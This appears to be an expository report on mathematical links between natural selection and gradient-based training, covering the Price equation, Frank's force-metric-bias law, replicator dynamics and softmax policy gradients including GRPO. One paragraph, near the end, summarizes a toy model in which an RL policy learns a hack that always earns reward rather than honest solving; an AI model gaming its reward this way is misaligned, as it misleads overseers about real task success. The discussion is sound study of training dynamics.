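# The mathematical correspondences between natural selection and gradient-based optimization

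## Selection, gradient descent and kinds of mathematical correspondence

In natural selection, heritable variants that leave more descendants become more common in a population. Gradient descent, the procedure behind most modern machine learning, repeatedly changes a model's adjustable numbers by a small amount in the direction that most reduces the model's error. Biologists, physicists and computer scientists have found several mathematical links between the two. Some results fit both processes into one formula, while others prove that a simple model of mutation and selection behaves like gradient descent when the mutations are very small. These links interest biologists who want to borrow theorems from optimization, engineers who design training methods, and people who argue from evolution to the risks of AI. Authors use the word "equivalent" for links of very different strength, so it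 helps to define both processes exactly before comparing them.

### The selection step

A gene can exist in several variants, called alleles. An organism's genotype is the set of alleles it carries. Offspring receive copies of their parents' alleles (inheritance), and occasionally a copy differs from the original (mutation). Bacteria carry one copy of each gene and reproduce by dividing, so a bacterium's descendants have its whole genotype, apart from new mutations. Sexual reproduction breaks up genotypes, so parents pass on alleles but not whole genotypes.

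The fitness of type $i$, written $w_i$, is the expected number of descendants that an individual of that type contributes to the next generation. It belongs to the type: a well-adapted bacterium that happens to land in bleach does not lower it. Let $q_i$ be the frequency of type $i$, meaning its share of the population. The mean fitness is then $\bar w = \sum_i q_i w_i$. Over one generation the number of individuals of type $i$ grows by the factor $w_i$ and the whole population grows by the factor $\bar w$, so the new frequency is

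$$q_i' = q_i\,\frac{w_i}{\bar w}.$$

This is the selection step, and the ratio $w_i/\bar w$ is the relative fitness of type $i$.

Suppose a population of 1,000 bacteria has 100 of type A, which leave 1.2 descendants each on average, and 900 of type B, which leave 1.0. The next generation has 120 of type A and 900 of type B. Mean fitness is 1.02, so A's frequency rises from 10 percent to 0.10 × 1.2 / 1.02, or about 11.8 percent. If the two fitnesses stay fixed, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.2 every generation, and A reaches 41 percent after ten generations and 81 percent after twenty. With fitnesses of 6 and 5, the population would grow much faster but the frequencies would be the same, because they depend only on the ratio of the fitnesses.

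Real cases can be much faster. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* describes a macaque infected with SHIV, a monkey immunodeficiency virus that carries part of HIV. The animal received an antiretroviral drug twelve weeks into the infection. The amount of virus in its blood fell, then recovered as a resistant mutant spread. By week 16, about 65 percent of the virus carried the resistance mutation. The virus has a generation time of about a day and an effective population of roughly 150,000. If the mutant started as a single copy when treatment began, it must have left about 1.6 times as many descendants per generation as the original strain.

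The selection step omits population size, so a population on its way to extinction can pass through the same frequencies as a thriving one. It also omits chance. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) separates the short-term fitness that a modeller assigns to a type from the long-term outcomes that follow from it. Its first example is the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's result that a single new mutant with fitness $1+s$, in an otherwise steady population, escapes extinction with a probability of only about $2s$ (for small $s$ and a standard assumption about the spread of offspring numbers). A mutant with a 1 percent advantage therefore dies out about 98 times in 100. The formula also allows $w_i$ to change from one generation to the next. Under frequency-dependent selection, a type's fitness changes with how common the various types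 are.

### The gradient step

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has many billions of them, and together they form a long list, the parameter vector $\theta$. The loss $L(\theta)$ measures how badly the model does with those parameters. In the usual set-up, which *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) describes, a loss function compares the model's output with the right answer on each training example, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss over the examples. The designers use this average as a proxy for the loss on new cases, which is what they want to be low.

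The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to every parameter, which software computes with an algorithm called backpropagation. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent steps the other way:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is a positive number that sets the size of the step. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) sets an exercise on the function $L(x,y) = 10x^2 + y^2$, whose graph is a narrow valley. At the point (1, 1) the loss is 11 and the gradient, $(20x, 2y)$, is (20, 2). A learning rate of 0.05 leads to (0, 0.9), where the loss is 0.81. A rate of 0.01 leads to (0.8, 0.98), where the loss is about 7.4. With a rate of 0.1, $x$ alternates between 1 and −1 forever. The slope at a point is a reliable guide to the loss only close to that point, and the size of the step has to be chosen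 separately.

Averaging the gradient over millions of examples before every step is slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead draws a small random sample of the examples, a minibatch, and steps down the gradient of the loss on that sample. The standard analysis, as presented in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), assumes that the sampled gradient is correct on average and that its noise is bounded. A single step can still go the wrong way. For example, suppose a model has one parameter and is trained on two examples, with losses $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta-3)^2$. The average loss is lowest at $\theta = 2$. Starting from 2.5 with a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the first example leads to 2.2, which is better, and a step on the second leads to 2.6, which is worse. The average of the two outcomes is 2.4, the same as a step on the full gradient.

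### What each process changes

The selection step changes only the frequencies of types. In the bacterial example, type A becomes more common, but no individual bacterium changes. Because the step multiplies each frequency by a number, a type with frequency zero stays at zero. Selection alone therefore cannot introduce a new type, and in a closed population without sex, only mutation can. A gradient step involves no frequencies. It replaces a single parameter vector with another that may never have existed before.

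Comparing the two processes requires a quantity that both change. The usual choice is the population mean of a trait, $\bar\theta = \sum_i q_i\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the trait value of type $i$. If type A has the value 1 and type B the value 0, the first generation of the example moves the mean from 0.10 to about 0.118, although every bacterium still has a value of 0 or 1. The question is then whether the mean changes as a parameter vector would under gradient steps on fitness, which go uphill because higher fitness is better, unlike higher loss. The other common choice is to shrink the population to a single individual and track that individual.

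A result about one of these objects may not apply to another. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies population equations to lineages of AI models, in which better-performing models are more likely to become the parents of the next ones. The paper adds that this does not imply that SGD within a single training run obeys the same equations. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) does discuss SGD as a case of cumulative selection, but records the objection that the variation is not fully random because the gradient biases it. The objection seems strong, since plain SGD has no rival variants to select among at any step.

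### Four claims that go by the name of equivalence

The weakest claim is that one bookkeeping identity covers both processes. An experiment with stickleback fish, also from LibreTexts, illustrates such an identity. Biologists released young fish into four freshwater ponds and tracked three genotypes at a gene that controls armour plates. The genotype with one copy of each allele made up 23 percent of the juveniles and 53 percent of the adults, and dividing the second number by the first gives a relative fitness of 2.3. The genotype with two copies of the full-armour allele fell from 55 percent to 21 percent, a relative fitness of 0.4. This calculation runs the selection step backwards, inferring fitness from the change in frequency, so the calculated fitnesses always fit the data perfectly. They would have done so even if the fish had died purely at random.

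The Price equation is a general formula for the change in an average. It defines fitness from the frequencies before and after the change, a definition that Frank (2025) calls tautological in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. When two processes share this identity, any relation that follows from the definitions holds in both. Forecasts do not carry over from one process to the other, because the identity contains no rule for what the fitnesses will be next time. In *Direct From Darwin*, which derives training algorithms from a model of evolution, Grimmer (2026) criticizes Frank's law as "taxonomic rather than generative" because it can sort the parts of any algorithm under common headings but cannot be used to identify which evolutionary mechanism, if any, would produce that algorithm. This criticism looks right, and Frank concedes much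 of it, describing the law as a notational partition that is valuable because it makes comparisons easy.

A shared equation of motion is a far stronger claim. It means that the same fixed rule determines the next state in both processes, once the terms of one are translated into the terms of the other. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, is the clearest example. The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability times its likelihood (how probable the hypothesis made the evidence), divided by the average likelihood. Replacing "hypothesis" with "type" and "likelihood" with "fitness" gives the selection step. If a hypothesis starts at 10 percent and makes each of twenty observations 1.2 times as probable as its only rival does, it ends at 81 percent, just as type A did.

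When two processes share an equation of motion, any theorem proved from the equation applies to both, including results about whole trajectories, resting points and speeds, provided both meet the theorem's conditions. With fixed fitnesses, the selection step never lowers mean fitness. Under frequency-dependent selection, the equation looks the same but produces different motion, and mean fitness can fall, as Sewall Wright, one of the founders of population genetics, recognized. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* models this effect with two types. The likelihood in Bayes' rule does not depend on how probable the hypothesis already was, so the correspondence between selection and Bayes' rule does not cover frequency-dependent selection.

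Some results show only that two processes change in the same direction on average. SGD and full gradient descent correspond in this way, since SGD's steps are right on average. The correspondence is local. If the steps are small enough, the objective improves on average, and the average motion stops at the same points. The step lengths and the noise can still differ. For example, the full gradient can be zero at a point where half the training examples push two parameters up together and the other half push both down together. SGD on single examples moves the two parameters in lockstep there, while a process that adds an independent random change to each parameter can move them in any direction. Both processes have an average step of zero at that point, but after a thousand steps they may well be in quite different places.

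Finally, two processes may behave alike in a limit, as some quantity goes to zero. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a very simple scheme that needs no population. It adds a random number of typical size $\sigma$ to each parameter of a neural network and keeps the mutated network if its loss is no higher. If the loss has risen by $\Delta U$, the scheme keeps the mutated network with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta U}$, where $\beta$ sets how strict the test is. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, this becomes gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$, plus random noise.

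At any nonzero mutation size, facts about gradient descent apply to such a scheme only approximately, and the accuracy of the approximation has to be checked, as Whitelam and colleagues did by simulation. The amount of computation needed does not carry over at all. Smaller mutations improve the approximation but slow the search. Because the learning rate contains a factor of $\sigma^2$, mutations a tenth as large need about a hundred times as many trials to make the same progress.

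Limit results also differ in the evolutionary model they start from. Grimmer accepts the mathematics of Whitelam and colleagues but considers it useless to a biologist, because the acceptance rule comes from statistical physics and not from population genetics. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023) derives a limit equivalence for a class of algorithms that is rooted in population genetics. The quantity that goes to zero can also differ. In Frank's account, the slopes of fitness across a population become gradients as the population's spread around its mean shrinks, so the condition is on the amount of variation rather than the size of mutations. Frank's paper thus contains both an identity and a limit, and reading "universal law" as covering both in the same sense overstates what it proves.

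This report covers which correspondences of each kind people have proved between natural selection and gradient-based training, and what each proof assumes about genes, populations or loss functions. It also covers how a breeding population still differs from a training run when those assumptions hold.

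## The Price equation as a common description of selection, Bayesian updating and learning

An average can change because its weights change or because the values being averaged change. In 1970, George Price published an equation that separates these two causes. It requires no assumptions about genes, so people have also applied it to beliefs, songs and machine-learning algorithms.

### Splitting a change in an average

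As before, the population mean of a trait is $\bar\theta = \sum_i q_i\theta_i$. One generation later, let $q_i'$ be the share of the new population that descends from type $i$, and $\theta_i'$ the average trait value among those descendants. The mean has changed by $\sum_i q_i'\theta_i' - \sum_i q_i\theta_i$. Subtracting and adding $\sum_i q_i'\theta_i$ gives

$$\Delta\bar\theta = \sum_i (q_i'-q_i)\,\theta_i + \sum_i q_i'\,(\theta_i'-\theta_i).$$

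The first sum is the change in frequencies with trait values held fixed, and the second is the change from parents to offspring. If fitness is scaled so that its mean is 1, the selection step is $q_i' = q_i w_i$, and the first sum becomes $\sum_i q_i(w_i-1)\theta_i$. This is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when types with high trait values leave more descendants than average. Writing $\Delta\theta_i$ for $\theta_i'-\theta_i$ and $\mathrm{E}$ for an average over the parents gives the Price equation:

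$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta).$$

Biologists call the first term selection and the second transmission. Suppose 100 bacteria are exposed to an antibiotic and each carry one, two or three copies of a resistance gene. Extra copies help, but a dividing cell sometimes fails to pass one on.

| Copies in parent | Parents | Descendants per parent | Descendants | Average copies in descendants |
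|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 30 | 1.0 | 30 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 20 | 1.5 | 30 | 2.7 |

The mean rises from 1.70 copies to 1.78. The selection term is (−0.10 × 1) + (0 × 2) + (0.10 × 3) = 0.20. The transmission term is (0.30 × −0.1) + (0.30 × −0.3) = −0.12, so the loss of copies cancels more than half of the increase from selection.

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, warns that the definition of $q_i'$ is easy to misread. For three-copy bacteria, $q_i'$ is 30 percent, the share of new bacteria descended from three-copy parents, although only 21 percent have three copies themselves. The transmission term also covers all change not due to selection, including the effects of mutation, a new food source or a lightning strike. The equation needs a map from descendants to ancestors, a requirement that *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings*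 aims to relax. In the standard form, every descendant traces back to one parent, so an immigrant with no parent in the first population cannot be included. For sexual species, Frank divides each offspring between its parents.

### From a regression slope to a gradient

Dividing the covariance by the variance of the trait gives the slope $\beta$ of the straight line that best fits fitness against the trait. The selection term is therefore

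$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) = \mathrm{Var}(\theta)\,\beta.$$

In the bacterial example, the variance is 0.61 and the slope is about 0.328, so their product is 0.20. This product is exact even though the best-fitting line passes through none of the three fitness values. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses this point because some authors have thought the equation assumes a linear relation between trait and fitness.

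To get from this slope to a gradient, suppose that the trait can take any value and that the number of descendants is a smooth function $W(\theta)$. Close to the mean,

$$W(\theta_i) \approx W(\bar\theta) + W'(\bar\theta)\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta).$$

The first part is a constant, which covaries with nothing, so the covariance of $W$ with the trait is about $W'(\bar\theta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$. Dividing by the variance, and by mean fitness to make fitness relative, gives

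$$\beta \approx \frac{W'(\bar\theta)}{W(\bar\theta)} = \frac{d\ln W}{d\theta}\bigg|_{\bar\theta}.$$

The neglected terms contain higher powers of the distance from the mean, so they shrink as the population's trait distribution narrows. With several traits, the variance becomes a covariance matrix and the slopes become the gradient of log fitness.

The curve $W(\theta) = 0.9 - 0.25\,\theta + 0.15\,\theta^2$ passes through the three fitnesses in the example. If every type moves to a tenth of its former distance from the mean, the slope falls from 0.328 to 0.293, which is close to the gradient of 0.286 at the mean. The selection term falls from 0.20 to about 0.0018, because the variance is a hundredth of what it was. When all types coincide at the mean, the variance is zero and selection stops. The limit therefore gives a direction but no step size, which an algorithm that updates a single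 parameter vector has to set separately.

### Bayes' rule with the same numbers

Suppose a box holds three kinds of coin. Half of the coins land heads 40 percent of the time, 30 percent are fair, and 20 percent land heads 75 percent of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it and gets heads. The average likelihood is (0.5 × 0.40) + (0.3 × 0.50) + (0.2 × 0.75) = 0.50. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and divides by this average, which gives posterior probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent for the three kinds.

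These are the shares of descendants in the bacterial example. The likelihoods divided by their average are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5, the same as the bacteria's relative fitnesses. Frank's 2025 paper uses this match to express Bayesian updating with the Price equation. (An earlier formula in that paper calculates relative fitness by dividing by an unweighted sum. The sum has to be weighted by the frequencies, as it is in the Bayesian version, or mean relative fitness will not be 1.) The transmission term is zero because the hypotheses about the coin do not themselves change during updating.

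Selection and Bayesian updating follow the same rule, so results about long runs apply to both. If a coin is fair, heads and tails will come up about equally often. One head and one tail together multiply the weights of the three hypotheses by 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 and 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19, so the fair-coin hypothesis eventually gains nearly all the weight. Each hypothesis has an average likelihood of 0.50 over a head and a tail, so the averages don't predict this outcome. The same holds for three types of bacteria in an environment that alternates between two states. If their fitnesses equal these likelihoods, all three have the same average fitness, but the type with the largest product takes over.

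People disagree about what this correspondence means. *Universal Darwinism As a Process of Bayesian Inference* treats natural selection as inference, and expresses regret that Frank, whose mathematics is so close to this view, prefers to describe selection with information theory. The algebra is the same under either description, but it doesn't settle what a population's "hypotheses" would be about. The coin hypotheses are about the coin, whereas a bacterium with three copies of a gene isn't a claim about antibiotics, but a cell that divides more often when they are present.

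### The force-metric-bias law

Frank's 2025 paper extends the same bookkeeping to training algorithms. Its general formula, the force-metric-bias law, is

$$\Delta\theta = M f + b + \xi.$$

The force $f$ is usually the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The metric $M$, called a preconditioner in optimization, is a matrix that rescales and rotates the force. The bias $b$ is any systematic change that the current force does not cause, and $\xi$ is noise with mean zero. For a population, $Mf$ is the selection term of the Price equation with several traits, and $b$ is the transmission term. For a single parameter vector, the same letters stand for quantities that the algorithm computes. In the table below, performance means the negative of the loss, so that every process goes uphill.

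| Process | Metric $M$ | Force $f$ | Bias $b$ | Noise $\xi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Covariance matrix of the traits | Slopes of relative fitness on the traits | Fitness-weighted change from parent to offspring | Chance in survival and reproduction |
| SGD | Learning rate, the same for every parameter | Gradient over all the data | None | Learning rate times the minibatch's error |
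| Newton's method | Inverse of the matrix of curvatures | Gradient | None | None |
| Adam | Learning rate divided by the recent size of each parameter's gradient | Current gradient | Push from earlier gradients | Minibatch error, negligible for very large batches |

Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes. On the narrow valley $10x^2+y^2$, the slopes at (1, 1) are 20 and 2, and the curvatures are also 20 and 2. The step therefore reduces each coordinate by 1 and lands on the minimum at (0, 0). Plain gradient descent needs a single learning rate that suits both directions.

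Adam is a widely used optimizer for training neural networks. It keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient, $m_t = (1-u)\,g_t + u\,m_{t-1}$, where $g_t$ is the current gradient and $u$ sets how slowly old gradients fade. It also keeps a running average of the squared gradient, $v_t$, and takes a step proportional to $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$. Frank assigns the $g_t$ term of $m_t$ to the force, the $m_{t-1}$ term to the bias, and the division by $\sqrt{v_t}$ to the metric.

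These processes differ in that the designer of an algorithm chooses $M$, while a population's $M$ is whatever variation it has. A population can therefore move only in directions in which it varies. If all its members have the same value of $x$, selection cannot change $x$, however steep the slope. A narrow population with a tenth as much variance in $x$ as in $y$ would move straight towards the bottom of the valley, as Newton's method does, while one with equal variances would follow the path of gradient descent.

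Frank describes the metric in both cases as inverse curvature, which overstates their similarity. Newton's method uses the curvature of the performance surface, while the metric in a population depends on the curvature of the trait distribution. A narrow distribution has a sharply curved peak and a small variance. The two curvatures agree if the distribution follows the surface, for example if the frequency of each $\theta$ is proportional to $e^{bU(\theta)}$, where $U$ is performance and $b$ is here a constant. A real population need not have this distribution, but Frank uses it to connect the two metrics and acknowledges that choosing a distribution is an arbitrary assumption.

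### The tautology objection

*The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, a history based on early workers' recollections, reports that by 1973 Price had told the biologist W. D. Hamilton that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not separate selection pressure from the properties of the population. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield later called it the "mathematical equivalent of a tautology". Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win, a team must score one more goal than its opponent.

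The complaint is correct about prediction, since the equation contains no rule for future fitnesses. If the bacteria's fitnesses and rates of loss stay the same for another generation, the mean will rise again, to about 1.84 copies. If the antibiotic runs out and extra copies become a burden, the mean will fall. The Price equation holds exactly in both cases. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* makes the same point about songs that people learn from one another, where the covariance may differ in the next cultural generation.

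Frank replied in 2012 that he had himself called the Price equation a mathematical tautology years earlier, and that much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in a more useful form. He added that any two exact descriptions predict equally well if they start from the same assumptions, so if the equation doesn't predict the future, that is because its user has left out the necessary assumptions. Adding a rule for fitness and mutation turns it into an ordinary model. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) cites a proof by Karen Page and Nowak that the continuous-time version is equivalent to a standard equation for selection with mutation. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know that the aim is to score more goals than the other team. On this view, the equation defines selection, which no particular model of selection could do.

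These replies answer the charge of uselessness, but van Veelen also has a more technical objection, which they do not fully meet. van Veelen (2024), in *The Generalized Price Equation*, shows that there is a whole family of such identities, one for every statistical model of how fitness depends on the trait. The usual version fits a straight line. Fitting a parabola to the same bacteria gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) = -0.25\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta) + 0.15\,\mathrm{Cov}(\theta,\theta^2),$$

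which also comes to exactly 0.20. The coefficient on the number of copies is now −0.25, where the straight line gave +0.328, although fitness rises from one copy to three on any account. Since both identities hold, the fact that they hold cannot show which coefficient, if either, describes the effect of a copy. Van Veelen argues that only the ordinary statistical work of choosing a model can do that. Sample size matters too. In van Veelen's smallest example, a parent with a certain gene has two offspring and a parent without it has none. The slope is 2 and the equation balances, but two parents cannot distinguish a useful gene from good luck.

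Gardner is right that variance times slope gives the selection term however badly the line fits, but van Veelen is also right that the slope may not measure the trait's effect on fitness. Van Veelen's point matters more for the comparison with gradient descent, because calling $f$ a "force" invites readers to treat it as a cause. A narrow population avoids part of the problem, since a smooth fitness function is nearly straight over a short range, but chance differences in fitness can still distort the slope however narrow the population is.

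### What the law leaves unspecified

Chance also creates a problem for the law's last term, the noise $\xi$. Frank derives $Mf$ and $b$ from the Price equation, then adds $\xi$ to complete the formula. Grimmer objects that nothing about evolution determines this noise. A further problem is that if $w_i$ is the number of descendants a type actually left, the covariance already includes the effects of chance, and there is nothing left for $\xi$ to represent. $\xi$ can represent chance only if $w_i$ is expected fitness, which Gardner recommends using to separate selection from chance. The noise is then the difference between the actual and expected outcomes, and its size depends on how many parents there are and how they reproduce. The law includes no model of this dependence, but Grimmer builds one.

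Adam gives the clearest example of Grimmer's broader criticism that the law only classifies algorithms. The law places Adam's momentum in the term that, for a population, represents the change from parent to offspring. To imitate momentum, offspring would have to differ from their parents in the direction of earlier progress, but Darwinian mutation is random with respect to that direction. Grimmer finds that Adam's momentum term must be altered before the algorithm can count as a faithful simulation of evolution, which the classification alone does not show.

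The law fits every algorithm, even one designed to increase the loss. A program that sets every parameter to zero fits it with $b = -\theta$ and the other terms equal to zero. This does not refute the law, which Frank accepts is not an empirical hypothesis, but it does mean that two processes can both fit the law without sharing a mechanism, so the fit is not evidence that they share one.

Restricting the formula's terms makes it informative. Suppose that bias and noise are zero, $f$ is the true gradient, and $M$ is positive definite, meaning that $f^{\top}Mf$ is positive for every nonzero $f$. A small enough step $Mf$ then improves performance by about $f^{\top}Mf$. These conditions cover gradient descent, Newton's method where the performance surface curves downward in every direction, and selection in a population that varies slightly in every direction and whose offspring resemble their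 parents. They do not cover Adam, because its momentum can carry the parameters past a minimum of the loss, so that the loss increases again.

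## Replicator dynamics as gradient ascent on population frequencies

The simplest fitness rule to add to the Price equation gives each type its own growth rate. In continuous time, this rule leads to the replicator equation. If the growth rates are fixed, the replicator equation is exactly gradient ascent on mean fitness, but only under an unusual definition of the distance between two populations.

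### From growth rates to frequencies

Suppose that $N_i$, the number of individuals of type $i$, grows at the rate $f_i$, so that $dN_i/dt = f_iN_i$. Write $x_i$ for the type's frequency (the $q_i$ of earlier sections) and $\bar f = \sum_i x_if_i$ for the mean growth rate. The mathematician John Baez, in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, differentiates $x_i = N_i/\sum_j N_j$ and obtains the replicator equation:

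$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i-\bar f).$$

A type's frequency rises if it grows faster than average, even if its numbers are falling. In this section, "fitness" means the growth rate $f_i$, which equals the logarithm of the number of descendants $w_i$ when a generation lasts one unit of time. If growth rates are fixed, each frequency $x_i$ is proportional to its starting value times $e^{f_it}$, so at every whole generation the curve gives the same frequencies as repeated selection steps.

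### Steepest ascent needs a measure of distance

The slope of mean fitness with respect to $x_i$ is $f_i$. A step $v$ in the frequencies must satisfy $\sum_i v_i = 0$, because frequencies add up to 1. The steepest direction is the one that raises mean fitness most for a given length of step, so it depends on how length is defined.

If the squared length is the ordinary $\sum_i v_i^2$, the steepest step makes $v_i$ proportional to $f_i$ minus the plain average of the fitnesses, which counts every type equally however rare it is. In 1979 the mathematician Shahshahani published a different measure for use in population genetics:

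$$\|v\|^2 = \sum_i \frac{v_i^2}{x_i}.$$

Maximizing $\sum_i f_iv_i$ for a fixed Shahshahani length, with the $v_i$ adding up to zero, requires $v_i$ to be proportional to $x_i(f_i-\lambda)$ for some constant $\lambda$. These steps add up to zero only if $\lambda = \bar f$. The result is the replicator equation. (The rate at which mean fitness then rises equals the variance in fitness, which is the starting point of Fisher's fundamental theorem.)

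Dividing by $x_i$ gives more weight to a change in a rare type, because such a change is easier to detect in a sample. In a random sample of 1,000 individuals, the observed share of a type is typically off by about 0.3 percentage points if its true share is 1 percent, and by about 1.6 points if it is 50 percent. A rise from 1 to 2 percent is therefore much easier to detect than one from 50 to 51 percent, and in Shahshahani's geometry it is about four times as long. Fisher information measures how easily data can distinguish two nearby distributions, as in this example. Steepest ascent with Fisher information as the metric is called the natural gradient, and *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) identifies the replicator equation with it.

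Take three types with frequencies 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Their mean fitness is 1.011, while the plain average of the three fitnesses is 1.367.

| Type | Frequency | Fitness | Change under the replicator equation | Change under the ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.0 | −0.0108 | −0.367 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1.1 | +0.0009 | −0.267 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.0 | +0.0099 | +0.633 |

The second type is fitter than 98 percent of the population, so selection makes it more common. The ordinary gradient makes it rarer, because the third type's fitness counts toward the unweighted average as much as if a third of the population belonged to it. Following the ordinary gradient eliminates the second type while the first still makes up about 97 percent of the population. Under the replicator equation, the second type rises to about 1.15 percent, then declines once the third type's spread pushes mean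 fitness above 1.1, but never disappears. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) proves that if fitness is bounded, no type present in the population can disappear in finite time.

Both directions raise mean fitness, and each is steeper when length is measured with its own metric. The ordinary gradient gains 0.78 per unit of ordinary length, against 0.68 for the replicator equation, but only 0.088 per unit of Shahshahani length, against 0.100. One can construct a metric after the fact that makes almost any process that steadily improves some objective a gradient ascent. Shahshahani's metric is more interesting because it does not depend on the fitnesses, and statisticians use it for reasons unrelated to evolution.

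### Square roots of frequencies

A change of variables gives the same result without an unusual metric. Let $x_i = y_i^2$. Since the frequencies add up to 1, the vector $y$ lies on a sphere of radius 1. Mean fitness is now $\sum_i f_iy_i^2$, whose ordinary gradient has the components $2f_iy_i$. Removing the part that points off the sphere leaves

$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = 2y_i\,(f_i-\bar f), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dx_i}{dt} = 2y_i\frac{dy_i}{dt} = 4x_i\,(f_i-\bar f).$$

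This is the replicator equation running four times as fast. A gradient method with the square roots of the frequencies as its parameters would therefore reproduce selection among fixed types if it took small enough steps on the sphere.

The choice of parameters matters because the sensitivity of $x_i$ to its parameter enters the calculation twice, first in computing the gradient and then in converting the change in the parameter back into a change in frequency. If the parameters are the square roots of the frequencies, the sensitivity is $2\sqrt{x_i}$, and its square is $4x_i$, which matches the factor $x_i$ in the replicator equation up to a constant. If the parameters are the frequencies themselves, the sensitivity is 1, so the factor $x_i$ is missing.

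### Softmax policy gradient

Machine-learning models usually store probabilities in a third way. In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy chooses among actions, and training makes actions that earn more reward more probable. A softmax policy gives each action $i$ a number $z_i$, called a logit, and chooses the action with probability $x_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Actions now correspond to types, probabilities to frequencies and expected rewards to fitnesses. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, work out gradient ascent on the logits:

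$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i-\bar f), \qquad \frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\Big[x_i\,(f_i-\bar f) - \sum_j x_j^2\,(f_j-\bar f)\Big].$$

Here each advantage $f_i-\bar f$ is multiplied by one more factor of the action's own probability than in the replicator equation. With the numbers in the table, the third action gains 0.0002 per unit of time, compared with 0.0099 under selection. The second action gains 0.0001, so the third grows less than twice as fast as the second, although its advantage is eleven times as large.

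The gap widens when the fitter type starts out rarer. If only the first and third types exist and the third starts at 1 percent, it reaches half the population after 4.6 units of time under the replicator equation and after 54 under softmax gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1. If it starts at 0.1 percent, the times are 6.9 and 506. A higher learning rate shortens both softmax times, but the second is still more than nine times the first.

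Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* applies this to a policy that can solve 80 percent of its tasks honestly or use a hack that always earns the reward. If the hack starts rare enough, the policy first learns to work honestly and switches to the hack only after much more training. A rare hack would also win eventually under the replicator equation, but much sooner. Geodesic presents these models as intuitions to be tested, not as evidence about language models.

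Selection and softmax gradient ascent also treat equally good options differently. Under the replicator equation, two types with the same fitness keep the same ratio. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) proves that under softmax gradient ascent, the more common of two equally good options keeps growing relative to the other. For example, if two equally good options start at 2 percent and 1 percent, and a worse one has the remaining 97 percent, selection will have brought the good ones to 66 and 33 percent by the time the worse one is down to 1 percent. Softmax gradient ascent will have brought them to about 97 and 2 percent.

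GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares a language model's answers within a group, falls between the replicator equation and the ordinary policy gradient. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) sort answers into good and bad and let $p$ be the probability of a bad one. The ordinary policy gradient changes $p$ at a rate proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$, while the replicator equation's rate is proportional to $p(1-p)$. GRPO also divides each reward's advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in the group, so with a perfect grader its rate is proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$. Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection, which is accurate for the direction of change but not for its speed. In their analysis, GRPO also lets the good answer that was most common at the start take over from the other good ones.

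This applies to policies with a separate logit for each option. A real network calculates its logits from shared parameters, so making one answer more probable changes the probability of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an update for this case that replaces each answer's own advantage with a weighted sum over many answers. The weights depend on how strongly the shared parameters link the answers. The update still resembles the replicator equation, but an answer's "fitness" now depends on other answers as well.

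Experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues show that a network can behave like a mixture of competing types. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to answer as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" otherwise. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then made the model answer as Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40 percent to zero, although the questions themselves were the same. The researchers built this mixture on purpose, so it is uncertain how well the picture fits models not designed as mixtures.

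### Neural replicator dynamics

Hennes and colleagues remove the extra factor by changing one line of the algorithm. Their method, neural replicator dynamics, skips the derivative of the softmax and moves each logit by the advantage itself:

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = f_i-\bar f.$$

With one logit per action, this method gives exactly the replicator equation, and in discrete steps it is a form of the multiplicative weights algorithm. In a neural network, it uses the natural gradient only at the softmax output and the ordinary gradient for everything before it, so it no longer matches selection exactly.

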